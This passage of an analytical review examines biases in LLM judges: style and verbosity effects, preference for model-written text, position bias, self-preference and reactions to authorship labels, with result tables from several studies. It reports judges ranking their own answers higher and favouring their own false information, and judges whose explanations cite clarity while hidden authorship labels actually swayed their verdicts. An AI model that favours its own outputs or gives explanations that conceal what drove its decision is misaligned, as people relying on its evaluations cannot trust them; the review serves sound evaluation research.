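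|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 → 0.38 | 0.80 → 0.89 | 0.90 → 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.57 | 0.12 → 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.88 | 0.57 → 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 → 0.49 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.63 → 0.83 |
| All four | 0.566 → 0.501 | 0.504 → 0.759 | 0.554 → 0.899 |

Both baseline rates count a tie as a failure, so averages of 0.504 and 0.554 don't imply that the judges were guessing. A judge that ties 40% of pairs and guesses on the rest would score 0.30. Llama may have scored 0.14 because it tied most pairs, or because it preferred the worse ideas for some other reason, but it can't have reliably recognised substance and preferred ideas without it. The number of ties would show which explanation is right. Llama also lowers the average considerably, since the other three judges have a mean AWR of 0.70.

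The paper's title doesn't summarize the baseline results well. The judges chose the better idea slightly more often when the worse one had persuasive packaging (0.554) than in the pairs that tested substance alone (0.504). The two sets contain different kinds of pairs, so this doesn't prove that packaging has no effect. A cleaner test would compare how often the plain idea beats the flawed one with how often it beats the same flawed idea presented confidently. SciStyleBench already contains both variants, so the researchers could calculate this from their existing scores.

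Relevant literature lowered the average SBI from 0.73 to 0.32, but the SRR also fell, from 0.54 to 0.44. Judges whose scores bunch together would produce both results, because they would react less to both style and substance, so the lower SBI may not be an improvement. The researchers give OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, as an extreme example. It had an SBI of 0.078 in the fixed-literature setting and scored zero on both of the other measures. They rightly warn against using the SBI alone, because invariance to style means little unless the judge is also sensitive to errors.

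SciStyleExtractor raised both substance measures for all four judges, but it also made two of them, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V3.2, more biased by style according to the study's own index, SBI. The rise in SRR is also odd, because a note about style should do little to help a judge find a logical flaw. The extractor may have learned to recognise the damaged variants, which were all written by the same DeepSeek model, and the judges may have identified them from its notes. Testing the extractor on flaws written by people would help rule this out.

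The alternatives did worse overall. Telling the judges to think about style left the averages almost unchanged (0.581, 0.551 and 0.571). Having a large model write the notes raised the AWR to 0.853 but also the SBI to 0.999, apparently because the judges overcorrected.

#### What the Style Bias Index compares

The researchers present the plain version as the neutral reference for the SBI and the paraphrase as a control for rewriting. With $J$ for the score, the difference inside the index is

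$$\big|\,(J_{\text{variant}} - J_{\text{plain}}) - (J_{\text{paraphrase}} - J_{\text{plain}})\,\big| = \big|\,J_{\text{variant}} - J_{\text{paraphrase}}\,\big|$$

The plain score cancels out of the SBI, so the index compares each variant with a paraphrase of the original, which may contain plenty of rhetoric. That comparison is legitimate, but it doesn't measure departures from neutral prose.

The index then averages the absolute values, so it counts random variation as bias. Suppose a judge has no style preference, but its scores for the same text vary around a mean with standard deviation σ. If the variation is roughly normal, the expected absolute difference between two scores is

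$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,\sigma$$

Random scoring noise with a standard deviation of 0.50 would be enough to produce the baseline SBI of 0.566 without any bias. Noise of that size is common. In *Style Over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had six LLMs review the same ten papers ten times each, and the standard deviations of the overall ratings ranged from 0.48 to 1.24 on a ten-point scale. The judges and task differed from SciStyleBench's, so these figures don't show how much of its index is noise. Scoring each paraphrase twice and taking the absolute difference would show how much is.

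The same doubt applies to the study's most practical result, which would matter to anyone choosing which ideas to fund. Changing the style replaced 4.6% of the top five ideas and 15.9% of the top thirty, but some ideas would presumably have moved in and out if the judges had scored the same texts again.

Keeping the direction of each change avoids much of this problem. In their main experiment, Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference submissions in a more confident and a less confident style, with instructions to preserve the scientific content. They also made versions with features of native and non-native English, all of them grammatical. Three of the six reviewers show why direction matters:

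| Reviewer and comparison | First version scored higher | Second version scored higher | Any difference | Net preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, confident against hesitant | 40% | 6% | 46% | 34 points |
| GPT-5.5, confident against hesitant | 20% | 8% | 28% | 12 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, confident against hesitant | 36% | 27% | 63% | 9 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, native against non-native | 33% | 32% | 65% | 1 point |

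Gemini 3.5 Flash was the noisiest of the three reviewers rather than the most biased. Its scores differed most often, and about as often for native phrasing as for confidence, but the differences mostly cancelled out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its score less often but nearly always favoured the confident version. At an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude accepted the confident version and rejected the hesitant one for 21.0% of papers, and did the reverse for 2.8%.

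As a check that experiments on style often lack, the researchers told reviewers to give substantial weight to linguistic style. GPT-5.5 then favoured native phrasing 6.8 times as often as non-native, up from 1.3 times without the instruction. So the rewrites differed enough for a biased reviewer to react to them, which makes the original finding of a weak preference for native phrasing more convincing.

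They also tested the two kinds of style, tone and phrasing, against each other. One version of each paper had native phrasing but a hesitant tone, and the other had non-native phrasing but a confident tone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 24% of papers and the hesitant version higher for 4%. This comparison has the same design as the decisive pair, with phrasing in place of accuracy. Adding a false result to the confident version would make it a test of style against facts.

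#### Style edits that add substance

SciStyleBench's verbose variant expands an idea "with additional detail", some of which may be substantive. If the original proposes testing a drug on mice and the verbose version names the strain, the dose and the length of the trial, a judge has reason to think the more specific plan is more feasible. The benchmark would count the higher score as style bias. This may partly explain why feasibility ratings shifted so much with style (an index of 0.70, compared with 1.19 for clarity).

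Two annotators checked a sample of variants against their sources and found that 92.5% of the 40 verbose versions preserved the scientific substance and 90% were of equal quality. The versions that combined grand, novel and practical framing did worse, at 87.5% and 82.5%. These are good results for automated rewriting, but if roughly one in six of the combined versions differs in quality from its source, some of the judges' reactions to them may be fair. The paper's text describes a check of 320 pairs, but its table lists 240. The other 80 may be the novelty and application variants, which the table leaves out.

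### When a preference for style is a bias

Whether a style preference is a mistake depends first on what the judge is asked. If the judge has to pick the more accurate answer, any effect of style is a mistake. If it has to pick the better answer for a student, clear writing should count for something, and the issue is how many factual errors it can outweigh.

Confidence is hard to separate from content because a hedge can be part of a claim. In the peer-review experiment, the hesitant versions contained 13.6 hedges per thousand words, up from 1.5 in the originals. The confident versions changed much less, with 0.8 hedges per thousand words and slightly more words that signal certainty. All six reviewers scored the hesitant versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly higher, so the main effect was a penalty for heavy hedging. Macharla Vasu and colleagues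 treat this as rewarding rhetoric, but a reviewer who sees authors qualify almost everything could reasonably suspect that their evidence is weak, even though that suspicion was wrong here because the evidence hadn't changed.

Another way to identify a bias is to check whether people share a judge's preference. *Judging the Judges* did this for markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold text. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote two versions of its answer to each of 50 questions, one in markdown and one in plain prose, with the same content. Five LLM judges compared the versions in both orders and could declare a tie. For 30 of the pairs, the study's author and a volunteer then chose which version they would rather read and use.

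| Who chose | Markdown | Plain prose | Markdown, counting a tie as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, average | 57% | 43% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 57% |

Four of the five judges chose markdown far more often than the people did. The study concludes that their preference is a bias, not a sign that markdown is easier to read. The pattern is clearer when ties count as half a win, because Llama's preference is then as strong as Claude's and GPT-4o matches the people exactly.

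Two people are a very small sample, however. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on only 53% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. The study's 13-point margin of error treats their 60 choices as independent, even though both people read the same 30 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97% would still fall outside a wider margin, but a wider margin wouldn't show what a larger and more varied group would prefer. The study excluded a third volunteer's choices because that person had chosen the first answer every time.

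The judges' preference for markdown also varied by topic. On maths questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred markdown every time. In creative writing, Claude had no overall preference, and GPT-4o leaned towards prose. Some of this preference may reflect real usefulness, since numbered steps help with a calculation but rarely improve a story. Each topic had only ten questions, and more people would have to judge each topic separately to settle this.

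A rate of 97% doesn't show that the preference is strong. The two versions had the same content, so a slight preference for bullet points could decide every pair. The people may have had an equally slight preference and applied it less consistently. A judge with a slight preference might drop it as soon as one answer contained a mistake. Comparing a markdown answer containing one false fact with a correct prose answer would test this, but the study didn't include that comparison.

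Agreement with human raters can show that a judge's formatting preferences are common, but not that they should outweigh correctness, because human raters can also give errors too little weight. The crowd workers in Wu and Aji's study barely penalised major errors.

### Training the preference away

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, tried to train judges to give errors more weight relative to style. They built 8,504 training examples in which the worse answer had a style that judges tend to like but contained a serious fault, such as a wrong fact or a reply to a slightly different question. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the bad answers. The researchers then discarded examples that two existing judges already got right.

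A version of Llama 3 8B trained on about 268,000 ordinary preference examples scored 66.3% on 80 hand-made test cases, each run in both orders. A second version, trained on the same data plus the new pairs, scored 85.0%, close to GPT-4o's 86.9%. The second version also did better on the other benchmarks tested, so it hadn't just memorised the tricks in the hand-made cases.

But a judge can pass such a test by learning to reject polished answers. GPT-4 wrote most of the bad answers in the new pairs, while a variety of models wrote the good ones, so a judge could score well by rejecting anything that sounded like GPT-4. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their data introduces a bias in the opposite direction and recommend using it only alongside other training data. If a judge with this opposite bias compared professors' answers with models' answers, it would prefer the models' less often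 and look fairer, even if it had become no better at finding errors. Pairs in which the polished answer is the correct one would reveal the bias, because a judge that had only learned to reject polish would start choosing false answers written in a plain style.

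## Results from comparisons of human and model answers

Few experiments separate style from accuracy when a person wrote one answer and a model wrote the other. Chen and colleagues came close in a 2024 study, where they put true and false answers into both human-written passages and models' rewrites of them. But the study had no control edits, and in its main test the models used the passages to answer questions instead of judging them.

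### Errors inserted into human and model passages

Chen and colleagues took 1,000 questions and passages from each of two sets of real search queries, Google's Natural Questions and Microsoft's MS MARCO. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 then rewrote the human passages. For example, one human passage says that Meat Loaf's album *Bat Out of Hell* came out in September 1977, and both models' rewrites repeat the date. The two models also invented false answers with the same grammatical form as the true ones. The researchers substituted these into the passages, so the study did not test mistakes that people or models make naturally.

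The table shows how often each model drew on its own rewrite instead of the human passage:

| Human passage | Model's rewrite | GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | LLaMA-2, Natural Questions | GPT-3.5, MS MARCO | LLaMA-2, MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | about 49% | about 39% | about 59% | about 32% |
| False | True | 71% | 81% | 69% | 68% |
| True | False | 30% | 19% | 31% | 33% |
| False | False | 64% | 65% | 58% | 50% |

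The first row is an estimate, because the paper gives one rate for all pairs of equal accuracy and another for pairs in which both passages were false. The estimate assumes that the pairs of equal accuracy included as many true pairs as false ones. It fits the paper's description of the models as roughly neutral between true passages, except that LLaMA-2 leaned towards the human ones.

When only one passage was true, both models used it 67% to 81% of the time, regardless of who wrote it. When both passages were false, three of the four rates were 15 to 26 points higher than when both were true. These two rows used the same method, while the middle rows used a different one, so this comparison somewhat strengthens the researchers' claim that models favour their own false information.

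A false answer invented by a model may fit more naturally into a model's sentence than into a person's. The human-written passage would then look edited, and the judging model might choose it less often for that reason. Replacing the true answer in both passages with another correct wording would test this.

Some evidence suggests that inserting the false answers left clues in the passages. Before the experiment, each model answered every question five times without a passage. On the questions it got wrong every time, GPT-3.5 still picked the true passage over the false one about 59% of the time on both Natural Questions and MS MARCO. LLaMA-2 did so 75% of the time on Natural Questions and 57% on MS MARCO. With no knowledge and no clues in the text, these rates should be about 50%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models inferred the likelier answer from patterns learned in training.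 A date that clashes with the rest of its passage would also push the rates above 50%.

### How the prompt changed the penalty for an error

When GPT-3.5 rated the quality of single passages, it seemed to penalise errors less in its own rewrites than in human text. The prompt for those ratings didn't show the question. A second prompt showed it and asked how suitable the passage was for answering it, again on a scale from 1 to 5. The published score counts give these averages for the two prompts:

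| Questions and prompt | Human, true | Human, false | GPT-3.5's rewrite, true | GPT-3.5's rewrite, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, quality | 4.00 | 3.91 | 4.13 | 4.09 |
| Natural Questions, suitability | 3.27 | 2.99 | 3.34 | 3.00 |
| MS MARCO, quality | 3.93 | 3.82 | 4.06 | 3.99 |
| MS MARCO, suitability | 3.44 | 3.04 | 3.46 | 3.04 |

Errors lowered ratings several times more under the suitability prompt than under the quality prompt, and they lowered the ratings of the rewrites at least as much as those of the human passages. GPT-3.5 now rated the true human passages clearly above its own false rewrites.

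So GPT-3.5's apparent leniency towards model prose was not fixed. Without the question, a judge has no basis for giving the album's release date more weight than, say, its sales. But showing the question also changed what the rating meant, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

The suitability prompt didn't help LLaMA-2 in the same way. On Natural Questions, it rated its own false rewrites 0.17 points higher than true human passages under the quality prompt and 0.41 points higher under the suitability prompt. On MS MARCO, the gap shrank from 0.31 to zero.

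### Long answers to the wrong question

*The Unreliable Judges*, a medical study from June 2026, compares 71 human experts with six LLMs as evaluators of written answers. It reports that the LLMs strongly preferred AI answers, although neither group could reliably tell which answers came from AI. The LLMs' scores rose and fell with surface features such as length and variety of vocabulary, while the experts' scores did not.

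The researchers shuffled the answers among the questions to test whether content affected the scores at all. In the contract law example, the judge would see the question about *Hyde v Wrench* with the answer about merchants' offers. The answer's wording, and therefore its style, would stay the same, but it would no longer help the student who asked. Long answers kept their high scores after the shuffle, but short ones did not.

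Shuffling preserves style better than any factual corruption does, but it tests something else:

| | Shuffled answer | Answer with an inserted error |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Unchanged | One or a few words changed |
| Claims | As true as before | One is now false |
| Relevance to the question | Mostly lost | Kept |
| What the judge needs to notice the fault | The question | Knowledge of the subject, or a source |

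A gap in medical knowledge can't explain why a judge misses a shuffled answer, because anyone who reads the question can see the mismatch, so the result for long answers is worrying. But a judge that passes the test may still accept a wrong dose, since it can reject an irrelevant answer without checking any facts.

Long medical answers might also keep their scores after shuffling because they are more likely to contain general advice, such as when to seek urgent care, that partly suits another question. Human experts' scores for the same shuffled pairs would show how much credit the long answers deserved.

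The researchers also tested verbosity by steering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it works. A common method has the model read wordy and concise texts, records the numbers it computes at some layer for each, and takes the average difference as a direction $v$. While the model judges an answer, the researchers replace its internal state $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where a positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards treating the text as wordy and a negative one pushes it the other way. The answer itself stays the same. In *The Unreliable Judges*, steering showed verbosity to be a major cause of the preference for AI answers.

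This is stronger evidence than a correlation between length and scores, because it doesn't require lengthening the answer, which could add content. But its strength depends on what $v$ captures, which could be detail as well as wordiness, since wordy texts usually contain more detail than concise ones. A large push in any direction can also disrupt a model, so steering needs a comparison with a push of the same size in a random direction, just as a corruption needs a control edit.

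Length doesn't sway models in every task. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 two passages that both contained the right answer, one of normal length and one of over 300 words. The models used the longer passage between 40% and 56% of the time. They only had to find a short answer, and the extra text didn't help with that.

### Rewritten text and newly written text

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found no general preference for model-rewritten text. They sampled 4,000 pairs of a search query and a human passage, 1,000 at each of four relevance levels assigned by human assessors. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the relevance of the originals and rewrites one at a time. The rewrites received slightly more low ratings than the originals. Replacing the originals with rewrites in an ideal ranking did not significantly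 change its score, which went from 0.883 to 0.868 on one year's queries and from 0.818 to 0.825 on the other year's.

The study used one rewriter and one judge, and its four-level scale could be too coarse to show a slight preference. However, both models came from the same family, which should have made a preference for the rewrites more likely.

The judge was also biased toward passages that another model had selected. On the first year's queries, the ideal ranking scored 0.892 and a ranking by Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.747 when human assessors labeled the passages. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the ideal ranking scored 0.864 and Flash's ranking scored 0.947. People had written the passages in both rankings, so this bias did not depend on prose style. An LLM judge could similarly prefer a model's answer because the model chose points that the judge considers relevant.

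In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that judges clearly preferred model text when the models wrote new summaries. They asked models to write summaries of about 100 words for 562 articles whose human summaries were 95 to 105 words long. Nine judges, with 1 billion to roughly 12 billion parameters, compared each model summary with the human one in both orders. The researchers counted a win only when the judge chose the same summary both times.

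The researchers then measured how many words and short phrases each model summary shared with the human-written one. All but the smallest judge chose the model summary more often as the overlap fell. The preference extended to summaries by a one-billion-parameter model, which hints that quality wasn't the only reason, but the researchers didn't check the summaries for accuracy.

Part of the rise in model wins at lower overlap would appear even if the judges' taste never changed. When two summaries are nearly identical, a judge has little basis for choosing and may go by position, which the researchers counted as a tie. The judges rarely chose the human summary at any level of overlap, so lower overlap mostly turned ties into wins for the model. The judges may therefore have found the difference easier to see rather than liked model prose more. The low-overlap summaries also had more room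 for better points, or invented ones.

The highest-overlap summaries differed in origin as well, because the researchers produced extra ones by asking models to rephrase the human text. This could help reconcile the studies. A rewrite inherits the human author's choice of points, while a newly written text reflects the model's own choice. Chen and colleagues tried both:

| Experiment | How the model text was made | What the judge had to do | Result |
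|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Rewrite of a human passage | Answer a question from one of two true passages | Roughly neutral, with LLaMA-2 leaning towards human text |
| Chen and colleagues | New passage written from the question and answer | Answer a question from one of two true passages | GPT-3.5 used the new passage 86% and 75% of the time, LLaMA-2 38% and 57% |
| Balog and colleagues | Rewrite of a human passage | Rate relevance, one passage at a time | No preference for rewrites |
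| Fang and colleagues | New summary | Choose the better summary | Preference for model text |
| Fang and colleagues | Rephrased human summary | Choose the better summary | Mostly ties |

GPT-3.5 strongly preferred the new passages. This result comes from only 100 new passages per question set, but the task was the same one in which GPT-3.5 was roughly neutral toward rewrites. The new passages were written directly from the question and were more relevant to it, which may have mattered more than who wrote them.

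The origin of the texts can't explain everything, and the task probably matters too. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes a study of résumé screening in which LLMs preferred their own résumés to human ones even with content quality controlled, with a bias of 68% to 88% across the models. Employers read a résumé partly as a sample of writing, whereas a passage is either relevant to a search query or not. Style may therefore matter little when a judge looks for one answer and much more when it chooses the better document. Testing this would require judging the same set of rewritten and new texts for relevance, accuracy and overall quality.

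The main statistic in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) may reflect the order of the summaries rather than the direct bias against human writing it seems to show. Six open-weight models compared human and model discharge summaries from a German hospital. Each model judged every pair with the human summary first, then again with it second. Between 17% and 34% of verdicts reversed after the swap, and for all six judges, reversals towards the model summary outnumbered those towards the human one, by a ratio of between 2.6 and 13.8.

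A judge that always picks the first summary will choose the human summary when it comes first and the model summary when the order is swapped. Every pair then looks like a reversal towards the model, even though authorship doesn't affect the judge's choice. The judge medgemma-27b-it reversed towards the model in 32% of pairs and towards the human in 2%. Its agreement with experts also fell from 54% to 30% when the human summary moved to second place. A strong preference for the first position could produce both results. Pairs in which a judge chose the same author in both orders would be better evidence of a bias against human writing.

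### Self-preference and judges from other families

When a judge prefers a model answer that it wrote itself, that preference might not extend to other models' writing. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured this in medicine, using only model answers. Eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst without seeing which model wrote them.

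The main measure keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge:

$$\text{rank bias} = \text{average rank from the other seven judges} - \text{rank from the answer's own model}$$

A positive value means that a model ranked its own answer closer to first place than the other judges did. A model that simply writes good answers gets no credit for self-preference, because every judge ranks the same text. All eight models had positive values, averaging 1.22 places. The published gaps and win rates imply these average ranks for four of them:

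| Judge | Rank it gave its own answers | Rank from the other judges | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Ansari and colleagues note that Opus had only the fourth-largest gap despite writing the best-ranked answers. The other judges already placed its answers second on average, so Opus could rank them at most one place higher, and it nearly did. As with preference rates near 100%, there was little room for a larger gap, so a small one doesn't show a weak preference.

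The average is also slightly inflated. When a judge moves its own answer up a place, another answer moves down, so each model's self-preference lowers the other models' outside rankings. With eight answers and equal self-preference, the measured gap is 8/7 of the true shift. The average of 1.22 would then correspond to a true shift of about 1.07 places, which is still large.

Holding the answer fixed doesn't prove that style causes a judge's preference, because the judge may share the answer's factual mistakes. A model that wrongly believes a drug is safe in pregnancy will say so in its answer and then approve the claim as a judge, while the other judges mark it down. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found this kind of shared mistake. The physicians' review of the answers was incomplete, so the rankings can't show whether the model or the other judges were right. *Do LLM Evaluators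 Prefer Themselves* (2025) uses questions with checkable answers, which let researchers test whether the favoured answer was better.

The basic control when comparing human and model answers is a judge from a different developer than the model that wrote the answers. The Llama judge in Salinas and colleagues' law study met this condition when it compared the professors' answers with Gemini's. A smaller model from the same family wouldn't be a safe substitute. Ansari and colleagues found a gap of 1.27 places between judges from the answer's family and judges outside it, although that figure includes models judging their own answers.

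It's better still to have judges from the model's own family and from other families compare the same pairs. Suppose a judge from the model's own family chooses the model answer 80% of the time and judges from other families choose it 70% of the time. On the logit scale, these preferences are 1.39 and 0.85. The difference of 0.54 may be self-preference. The remaining 0.85 could reflect better answers, or a taste for model prose that all the judges share. Fang and colleagues' judges also favoured summaries by other developers' models, so using an outside judge doesn't remove that shared taste.

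### Authorship labels and blinding

A judge might also react to being told who wrote an answer. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested this by attaching invented labels to pairs of answers and then swapping the labels. The text stayed the same, so any consistent change in the verdicts came from the labels. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 100 pairs of factual explanations from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories.

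GPT-4o chose the first story 78% of the time when that story was labeled "human" and the second "LLM", and 62% of the time when the labels were reversed. Gemini's rate fell from 83% to 61%. On the factual explanations, GPT-4o's rate fell only from 45% to 41%. A net change of four verdicts in 100 can't be statistically significant, because the p-value would be 0.125 even if only four verdicts changed, all in the same direction. Calling the author an expert had a larger effect. GPT-4o chose the first explanation 62% of the time when that one was labeled "expert" and the other "unknown", and 44% of the time when the labels were reversed.

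*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six judges, found a similar pattern. On factual questions, swapping the human and LLM labels shifted the choices of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3 70B by 6 or 7 points towards the answer labelled human. On stories, the shift ranged from 7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 45 for Gemma 3 27B.

These labels pushed verdicts towards supposedly human work, so they can't explain a preference for model answers. An experiment that accidentally revealed whether a person or a model wrote each answer would probably underestimate that preference. However, the judges are old models, and newer ones may react less to labels. Naming the models in Ansari and colleagues' medical experiment reduced the average self-preference by only 0.09 places, or about 8%. All the labels in that experiment named models,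 so the result doesn't show how those judges would treat a person's name.

Asking a judge to explain its verdict is a poor way to check whether labels influenced it. In *The Silent Judge*, no judge cited a label in its explanations, even when swapping the labels had changed its choice. The judges cited clarity or completeness instead. In the follow-up, two judges often mentioned labels giving the date of an answer, but no judge mentioned authorship in more than about 2% of its explanations.

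The control is to remove names from the prompt and the answers, including phrases such as "as an AI model". This may not hide the author completely. In Pakull and colleagues' study, experts agreed almost perfectly about which discharge summary a person had written (chance-corrected agreement of 0.93), although the LLM judges agreed with them much less consistently. An experimenter can ask the judge, in a separate conversation, to guess who wrote each answer. If the judge prefers model answers just as often when it guesses that a person wrote them, recognising the author isn't the reason for the preference. Adding false author labels to the same pairs and swapping them would also show how much the stated author can change the verdict.
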